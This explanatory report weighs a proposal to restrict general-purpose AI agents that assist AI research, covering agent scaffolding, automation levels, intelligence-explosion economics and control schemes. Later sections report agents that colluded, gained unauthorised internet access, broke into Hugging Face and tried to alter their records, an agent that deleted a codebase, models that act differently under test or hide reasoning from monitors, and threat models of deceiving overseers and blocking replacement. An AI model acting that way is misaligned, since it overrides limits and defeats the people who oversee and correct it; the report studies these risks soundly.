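# General-purpose AI agents that can assist AI research as a target for restriction

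## What is a general-purpose AI agent, and how can it help with AI research?

A general-purpose AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction and can do many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't built for. Such agents write and run software, search the web and work through documents. AI research, the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper, consists largely of writing and running software, so these agents can help with it. The leading AI companies now use them for this every day. Some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers want governments to restrict such agents but not more specialised AI.

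### From model to agent

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually train a model rather than write its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program performs well on a large body of examples. People generally use AI systems, which combine one or more models with other parts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software, as an example of a system.

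*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A customer-service agent that looks up an order, issues a refund and closes the complaint meets this definition, though it does only one job. Claude Code, made by the company Anthropic, is a general-purpose agent. Programmers use it to build websites and repair software, and Anthropic's researchers use it to find out why a new model scored badly on a test.

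A narrow application is an AI system built for one kind of task. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any human but does nothing else. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is harder to classify. Many people would call it narrow, but Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose AI because biologists can adapt such models to related tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. Their definition sets a low bar for generality, so a law that used it could cover laboratory software that has nothing to do with agents.

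Turning a language model into an agent takes surprisingly little. By itself, a language model only produces a continuation of the text it is given. To make an agent, developers surround the model with ordinary software, known as scaffolding, that gives it the user's goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, a code editor and a command line. The model can then output a request to use a tool, for example to run a file. The scaffolding runs the file, adds the result (an error message, perhaps) to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model, which may then output a correction. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that the job is done or a person stops it. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the scaffolding also provides a memory, often just files of notes that the agent writes and can reopen later.

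*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own Claude models, describes a test that shows this loop and that the company repeats with each new model. The task is a small piece of AI research. Claude starts with code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute figure, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

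### One research project, from idea to trained model

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that staff at a leading AI company do, under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. To see where agents fit in, suppose a team suspects that its company's next model would be better at mathematics if the training data held more worked solutions.

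Agents can generate any number of research ideas, but someone has to choose which one to pursue. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems can predict which of two research ideas will do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. In practice, people still make the choice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research, states that people set the research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output.

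Agents are closer to being able to handle smaller research decisions, such as what to do next. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see the whole session, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, however, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent can therefore offer a useful second opinion, but it is still some way from being able to run a research programme.

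Once the team has settled on an idea, it needs code to mix in the worked solutions, train a model on the mixture and measure the result. Agents now write most of this code, while the engineer states the goal and reviews the output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Agents' skill is uneven, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks that concern inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

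Before trying such an idea on a full-sized model, the team trains several small models, some with the extra solutions and some without, and compares them. An agent can do much of this alone. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes a setup where the agent draws up a plan, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the results and updates a written report, for hours or days at a time. The researcher checks in occasionally and changes the priorities, because the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

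The next step is to interpret the results. If the models with extra solutions score higher, the gain may be real, or it may be due to luck or to test questions that ended up in the training data. Agents are good at finding many faults of this sort. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting, which would normally take a person two to three days. But agents also miss things. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which results to trust.

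If the idea still looks promising, the project needs a large number of worked solutions as training data. Preparing data means collecting text, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form that a model can learn from, all of which used to take a great deal of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies now use AI to generate and filter training data, and to supply the reward signal, the scores that mark a model's answers as good or bad during the later stages of training. People specify what the data should achieve. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, assesses each stage of its own project and finds much more room for autonomous AI in operational tasks of this kind than in design.

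The next step is the large training run, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a company cannot easily repeat it. People decide whether to start the run. Once it is under way, somebody has to watch for failing hardware and for signs that the model has stopped learning. Agents are well suited to this work, and Udinmwen gives a success rate of 79% for OpenAI's agents on checks of training runs.

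Last, the company tests the finished model for ability and safety. Agents build many of the tests and summarise the findings, while senior staff decide whether to release the model. How much control this gives the staff depends on how they reach their decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. A release decision differs from a trial, but the staff who make it also work from material that agents have prepared.

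### Three degrees of help

An agent can do any of this work with more or less autonomy, and it helps to distinguish three degrees. At the lowest, the AI assists a researcher who directs the work and checks everything. Chatbots from 2023 to 2025 already did this when programmers asked them for a few lines of code and pasted the answer into their own files.

At the middle degree, agents carry out whole projects under human direction. Anthropic published a clear example in April 2026, a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800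 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. OpenAI also places its own systems at about this degree. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

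At the highest degree of automation, agents would choose research problems, do the work, judge the results, train a successor and begin again, all without people. No company reports having reached this point, and Anthropic states that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of AI research that the company has measured. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which the company says would still work under human supervision.

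Published scales divide this range into more levels, and they disagree about what the top level means. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5, so a single task can reach 5, "autonomous", while people run the rest of the research. *ZGCM-1* reserves its highest level for AI that also identifies research objectives and coordinates work across stages. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes a top level at which ordinary research no longer needs people but institutions still oversee it. Pistillo and colleagues are stricter, and consider the handover complete only when agents have both the ability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. They add that company-wide averages can hide a single line of research in which AI leads every task. Companies decide how much authority to grant, so the same agent can be at the middle degree in one laboratory and near the top in another.

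A law that used the phrase "can assist AI research" without specifying which of the three degrees it meant would have an unclear scope. At the lowest degree, it would cover nearly every capable language model on the market, because finding a bug in a training script is AI research and any model that programs well can do it. At the middle degree, it would cover only the strongest agents of late 2026, but it is unclear exactly which ones would qualify. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen, and in the company's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Legislators would have to specify a minimum project length, a minimum success rate and a maximum amount of human help. At the highest degree, the law would cover no product on sale today, and unless it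 relied on forecasts, it would start to apply only after someone had built the kind of agent it was meant to prevent.

### The proposal

The simplest version of the proposal would restrict general-purpose AI agents that can assist AI research and leave narrow applications unrestricted. Hospitals could still use software that reads scans, for example, and delivery firms could still use route planners. The restriction could be a ban on building such agents, a licensing requirement, or limits on who may use them and for what.

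Other calls for restraint define their target more broadly. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein argues for a collective effort at arms control over self-improving AI and does not distinguish between agents and narrow tools. Anthropic favours having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI as a whole. Restricting only one kind of system should mean giving up less, since most of the uses people value in specialised AI would continue.

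Whether restricting these agents would work as promised depends on three questions. The first is whether they are the dangerous category. The case for restricting them rests on the fear that AI which improves AI will speed up progress until people lose control of it, but an agent that does no AI research may be dangerous for other reasons. The second is whether they can be separated from other agents, since the programming skill that is useful to an AI laboratory is also useful to a bank. The third is whether a regulator, tester or inspector can recognise such an agent, since what it can do depends on the scaffolding, computing power and permissions its owner gives it.

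## Why would the ability to do AI research make an agent especially dangerous?

An agent that makes training code run faster does no direct harm. The worry is about what follows. If agents speed up AI research, more capable AI arrives sooner, and some of it will be able to do things that are dangerous in themselves, such as breaking into computer networks or designing viruses. Testers, safety researchers and governments would have less time to prepare. The argument depends on five premises:

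1. AI agents can do most of the work of AI research, or soon will.
2. The better AI that results does still more research, so progress feeds on itself.
3. This loop is strong enough to overcome whatever slows research down.
4. The gains extend to dangerous abilities and do not stay within AI research.
5. Testing, safety research and public institutions do not speed up to match.

Some versions add that a flawed agent could pass its flaws on to the systems it builds, until people can no longer correct them.

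AI companies have published a good deal of data on the first premise. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic says AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The other premises are harder to check.

### From I. J. Good to the AI companies

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). In this process, now called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work better or faster. *The Economics of Recursive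 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term.

By 2026 many of the people making the argument worked for the companies that build the systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that their employers "could be close to automating AI research" and want the US government to support tools for pacing it.

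Field also interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 18 expected it to amplify other risks, such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks. But 16 accepted that AI can help to improve AI while expressing doubts about whether each improvement would make the next one come faster.

Some outsiders are more dismissive. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option to slow AI development, citing mostly evidence that AI writes more of its code. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that this evidence showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". The magazine noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing days before making that call, which is a reason to treat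 the company's forecasts with care. Economists have tried to use data to answer the separate question of whether the loop is strong enough.

### The mathematics of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues point out that research tends to get harder, so the explosion need not follow, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two causes. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, which economists call "fishing out". When many people work on a problem at once, they also duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes".

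Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a toy example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic to show that progress can speed up even as new ideas get harder to find. A single AI doing research writes three papers in three months, and the findings make it run twice as efficiently, so the same chips can now run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes four papers because the easy ideas have gone. Two copies can write four papers in two months, so the second doubling comes faster than the first. If it takes eight papers instead, the two copies need four months, and progress slows. Davidson called the first outcome "Foom" and the second "Fizzle". Which one happens depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

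Economists use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far, which can be measured in researcher-years. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

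Doubling efficiency requires increasing the total research effort to date by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the previous one. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

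| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 174 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 6.2 months | 0.6 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, about nine years for r = 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. Something would stop the process first, just as crowding eventually stops a population from growing exponentially, but the formula could still describe a long stretch of progress before then.

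If r is just above 1, progress accelerates gradually. At an r of 1.2, ten doublings take a little over six years, compared with ten years at a steady pace of one a year. The starting speed therefore also matters, and automation would raise it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. At that rate, the chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

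The same paper estimates how fast progress could become. It starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the current figure for training efficiency, and uses averages from three fields of AI research. Its formula treats the two kinds of diminishing returns separately, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The estimate assumes full automation, a constant r and no other obstacles.

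Even a feedback loop that slows down could be dangerous. Davidson noted that millions of new AI researchers might make progress ten times faster for a while before diminishing returns set in. He estimated that a year at that pace would bring an advance almost as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, to GPT-4. The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but a single large jump might overwhelm the people who test new models.

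### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

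Other researchers have studied different fields and measured effort differently. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains in several kinds of AI with the growth of research effort and concluded that r is probably above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers. Tadepalli's comparison also includes a study of computer vision by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

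| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several kinds of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

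Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The ranges were also calculated in different ways, so the table gives only a rough picture of the uncertainty.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data, including their own, are weak. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision. They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, which gives an r of about 1 but ignores everything OpenAI learned from universities. The underlying formula comes from the study of whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that grows a thousandfold.

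Some of the errors have a known direction. All the estimates for modern AI come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. If new methods worked only because the chips they needed were arriving at the same time, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, such as better scaffolding, and including those would raise r.

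Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain quantity from its plausible range, and progress took off in 49% of them. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement matters most. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress takes off, more than all the other inputs combined. AI companies could measure much of this improvement today.

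Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. They add that the gain per point appears to be rising. In November 2026, the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had until late 2025.

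### Scarce chips

The simple formula, in which more AI researchers mean more research, leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. At a company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

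How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if thinking is a good substitute, progress can take off in much the way the simple formula describes. If it is a poor one, progress with a fixed stock of chips takes off only if every discovery makes later ones much easier to find. But then progress could have taken off with human researchers alone, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure which case applies, but the data were inconclusive.

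Ho and Whitfill calculate an intermediate case, in which they assume that computing power accounts for about two thirds of what goes into research and that extra thinking can partly replace it. Under these assumptions, every estimate of r must be divided by three. Their own estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low to sustain the feedback loop.

Davidson has offered several replies. AI researchers could waste fewer experiments by finding bugs in advance, stopping runs as soon as the answer is clear, and analysing the results more thoroughly. Some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolding, need few large experiments. Efficiency gains also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This last reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the models. It is unclear whether they do. Small tests can be misleading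 about large models, though researchers have had some success predicting large-scale results from small ones. The companies' records of experiments would help answer the question.

Progress can still be dangerously fast when there is a limit on acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a later essay by Davidson, uses a version of the economists' model in which thinking is a fairly poor substitute for experiments. In that version, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI could speed up software progress only about 30 times. This rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but a decade of progress at the normal pace would then take four months.

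### Tasks that resist automation

People may also still be needed for part of the work. If they do a tenth of it and agents do the rest instantly, research goes only ten times faster. Research can speed up further only if the human share keeps shrinking.

Tadepalli builds this into his model. He finds that a loop can sustain itself only if the cost of running AI falls fast enough and AI also takes over new tasks fast enough. Greater numbers cannot make up for missing ability. He gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard formula implausibly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

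Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On METR's tests, the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in those tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. Some of this growth comes from extra computing power, but even after he subtracts that part, automation is fast enough in 85% of his simulations. In his model, efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

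This result depends heavily on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. METR's tests consist of software and research problems with clear goals. Other tasks can be short and still hard to automate, such as choosing which of two promising projects should get next year's chips, which may take an afternoon. Several researchers Field interviewed thought that AI would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or taste before it could make such choices well. They may be wrong, as sceptics of AI often have been, but a trend in task length can't show that they are.

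Training time also limits how fast the loop can run. A large training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are available. Ord shows that if each trip around the loop takes a fixed time, the growth curve can never become vertical, no matter how large the improvements are. Davidson replied to a similar objection in 2023 that a company with greatly improved methods could shorten its training runs. If software had become 10,000 times as efficient, training for one month instead of three would still give a gain of about 3,333 times. Companies can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Training time would therefore slow the loop and eventually cap its speed, but the cap might be far above today's pace.

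### Would dangerous abilities improve too?

A loop that made AI better only at AI research would be of limited concern. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the wider economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones, at least in the near term. The loop can run even if only the narrow abilities improve. AI can learn such work by trial and error because an agent can check within minutes whether a change made a program faster. Many other skills have no quick and reliable check.

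Cyberattack skills would probably improve along with research skills, because finding weaknesses in software, like AI research, involves writing code and seeing at once whether it works. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that progress in biology may depend more on slow and costly laboratory work. Progress that begins in only a few fields could still spread. For instance, every field would benefit if AI researchers found a way for models to learn a new field from very little data.

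Defences may take longer to deploy than attacks, even if AI speeds up work on both. AI could help protect computer networks as quickly as it helps break into them, although companies still take time to install repairs. AI might also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but the attacker has the advantage there because a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and injected into one person after another. Slow institutions, which some researchers expect to hold back the effects of AI in general, may not hold back an epidemic, because it doesn't depend on anyone adopting a new technology.

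### Could people keep up with automated research?

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026), a position paper, gives three reasons why automated AI research would be riskier than research by people. The first is that agents would write far more than people could read. Ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would generate about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people reading 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute would get through about 10^8 words a day, or one ten-thousandth of the output.

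Lermen projects that by September 2030 they could read only about one millionth, assuming that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Epoch AI's newer estimate for chip sales, from October 2026, is nine months, which would make the figure about one in 400,000.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since nobody reads a human researcher's every thought either. A manager looks at results, reads some of the code and asks questions. This works because people have some idea of what their colleagues are likely to get wrong or conceal, but they have much less idea of this with AI. The obvious remedy is to have other AI systems summarise the output or flag anything suspicious. Such monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lermen points out that models do not always write down the reasoning they use, and that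 agents looking for efficiency might adopt designs that reason without words. People also tend to stop double-checking a machine after it has been right many times.

The second reason is the feedback loop. In Lermen's model, which is simpler than the economists', research ability improves at a rate proportional to its current level. This gives steady exponential growth, the r = 1 case described above. AI progress already looks exponential, so the model doesn't by itself show that automation would make it faster. Lermen acknowledges that diminishing returns, scarce hardware and slow experiments could weaken the loop, and the economists' work is a better guide to whether they would.

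The third reason is that automation favours research on making AI more capable over research on making it safe. An agent trying to raise a model's score on a programming test can immediately measure whether it has succeeded. The best score on one such test, SWE-bench Verified, rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty has no comparable measure, and models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of this recognition in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

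There is some evidence against Lermen's third argument. The Anthropic project in which Claude agents outdid two human researchers was safety research, and it went well partly because it had a numerical score. Automation will also help with other safety problems if researchers can find ways to score them. But some questions, such as how a system should behave when two people with authority over it disagree, have no such score. Lermen's argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much agents speed up each kind of research.

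Rapid progress would also make it harder to learn from mistakes. At today's pace, companies and governments can see what goes wrong with one generation of models before a much stronger one appears. Ord notes that larger jumps between generations would remove that opportunity. In 17 of Field's 25 interviews, researchers raised the concern that institutions would fall further and further behind.

### Passing flaws to a successor

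Agents that do AI research could also affect the next model. They already write training data, help to score answers and build the tests that new models have to pass. An agent that has learned to make poor results look good might write training examples that do the same, or a scoring program that rewards doing so, and the next model would pick up the habit. This could happen even if nobody, including the agent, intended it. If the new model then helped to train its successor, the flaw could persist or grow.

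Ord raises the possibility that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could deliberately use its role in research to corrupt every system that came after it. With an ordinary faulty model, a company can go back to an earlier version, retrain it or stop. Lermen describes a situation in which the company can no longer do any of these, because a highly capable misaligned system has misled its overseers and can prevent its own replacement. An agent that can do research but takes no part in building its successors poses much less of this risk.

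An agent trying to take over by passing its own aims to a new model would need a reliable way to instil particular aims, which human researchers do not have. It would also have to leave no trace in the data, the code or the new model's behaviour. A company can make this harder by keeping older models to check the work and having people inspect the most important parts of training.

No one has reported an agent deliberately corrupting its successor, but agents have shown some of the behaviour this would require. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recounts that the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they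 had done. The incident shows that agents can work together outside their instructions and try to hide it, but not that they had lasting aims of their own to pass on.

The wider evidence for misalignment is also incomplete. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. Several experiments found worrying behaviour, but mostly in artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. The studies covered models released up to the middle of 2025, so they cannot show what the much stronger agents of late 2026 would do. Better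 measurements from AI companies could narrow the range of r within a year or two. The misalignment premise will probably remain a matter of judgement for longer because, as Uuk and colleagues note, a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour might be too dangerous to run.

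## How do general agents differ from narrow applications, and does the difference track the danger?

None of the five premises behind the fear of runaway AI research requires the AI to be general. A program that only found better ways to train AI could, in principle, satisfy all of them. Yet the proposal would restrict only general-purpose agents, so its supporters need a reason to think the danger comes with breadth. One reason is that a broad, independent agent is harder to predict and control than a narrow tool, whatever work it does. Another is that AI research is so varied that perhaps only a general agent could do most of it. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputes that research needs such an agent, and Google's AlphaEvolve now at least partly fits the alternative it describes.

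### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, focuses on control. It describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can be high in one and low in the others. Aguirre thinks the worst risks arise when all three are high, a combination that only humans have had so far.

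Generality matters because it makes a system hard to predict. A chess program may play a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will still be playing chess, whereas nobody can list in advance the kinds of things a general system will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and the model picked up abilities that its trainers did not predict or intend. Autonomy adds to the problem because there is no person who might notice a strange plan before it takes effect, and intelligence makes the plan more likely to work.

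Aguirre turns this into a legal scheme in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. Developers of systems that are high in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even without proof of negligence. Some could also face personal criminal liability. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. A personal assistant with modest abilities might qualify, and so might a very able system that only answers questions. Because developers would have to make the case, regulators would not need to classify every borderline system in advance.

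*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar contrast. It notes that AI already outperforms people at narrow tasks such as strategy games and protein folding, but its warning about an irreversible loss of control concerns generalist systems that act and pursue goals by themselves.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore research agenda, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adopts Aguirre's scheme. It rates a robotic lawn mower as highly autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. According to the agenda, even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because its scope is so narrow.

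The agenda also sorts safety methods by the property they limit. Developers can limit autonomy by running an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that prevents it from directly changing anything outside. This might have helped the software company whose entire codebase an AI agent deleted in July 2025. "Machine unlearning" limits generality by suppressing a model's abilities in a few high-risk fields, though it tends to remove some useful abilities too, and developers have struggled to make it last. Companies can limit intelligence by using weaker models for simpler jobs, since people often use the strongest models for summaries and simple factual questions. Lawmakers who worry about general agents therefore have options other than a ban, because the same agent might be acceptable in a sandbox or with a weaker model.

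All three properties come in degrees, and nobody has agreed on what counts as high. Aguirre admits that hard lines are difficult to draw, which is partly why he also wants fixed caps on computing power. The scheme itself does not mention AI research, which is a more serious gap for the present question. In a footnote, Aguirre suggests forbidding systems that can improve themselves autonomously. He also lists several ways in which AI already contributes to its own progress, some of which need no agent. For instance, a passive model can generate training data for its successor. The scheme explains well why a general agent would be hard to control, but it does not identify the systems that speed up research.

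### Agents that plan far ahead

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, reach a similar conclusion from how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward when it does well, and training pushes it towards whatever behaviour earns the most. People keep some control because they can withhold the reward. But if an agent plans over a long period far more effectively than people can, the plan that earns the most reward may be one that takes away this control, for instance by deceiving people until they can no longer interfere. Cohen and colleagues think the same incentive arises in long-term planning agents in general, however developers train them, presumably because almost any distant goal is easier to reach if nobody can stop the agent.

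Testing offers little help. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an article from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, argues that testers cannot find out whether an agent would escape human control without possibly giving it the chance. If they make the test safe, a sufficiently capable agent may recognise it and behave well. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

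This argument is theoretical and assumes that a trained agent goes on pursuing reward. Drexler had already questioned that assumption, pointing out that rewards shape an agent's behaviour during training but the finished agent works without receiving any. The agent could still have acquired other lasting aims during training, so his point weakens the argument without refuting it.

A long planning horizon would not be dangerous without breadth. Chess engines look further ahead than any grandmaster, but their plans contain only chess moves and cannot include the person who might switch off the machine. An agent's plans can threaten people only if it knows something about them and can act in many ways. But the argument does not depend on whether an agent can do AI research. An agent that managed a pension fund for decades might fit the description, while most research agents of 2026, which work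 for hours or days, might not. A law based on this argument would cover some systems that do no AI research and miss others that already speed it up.

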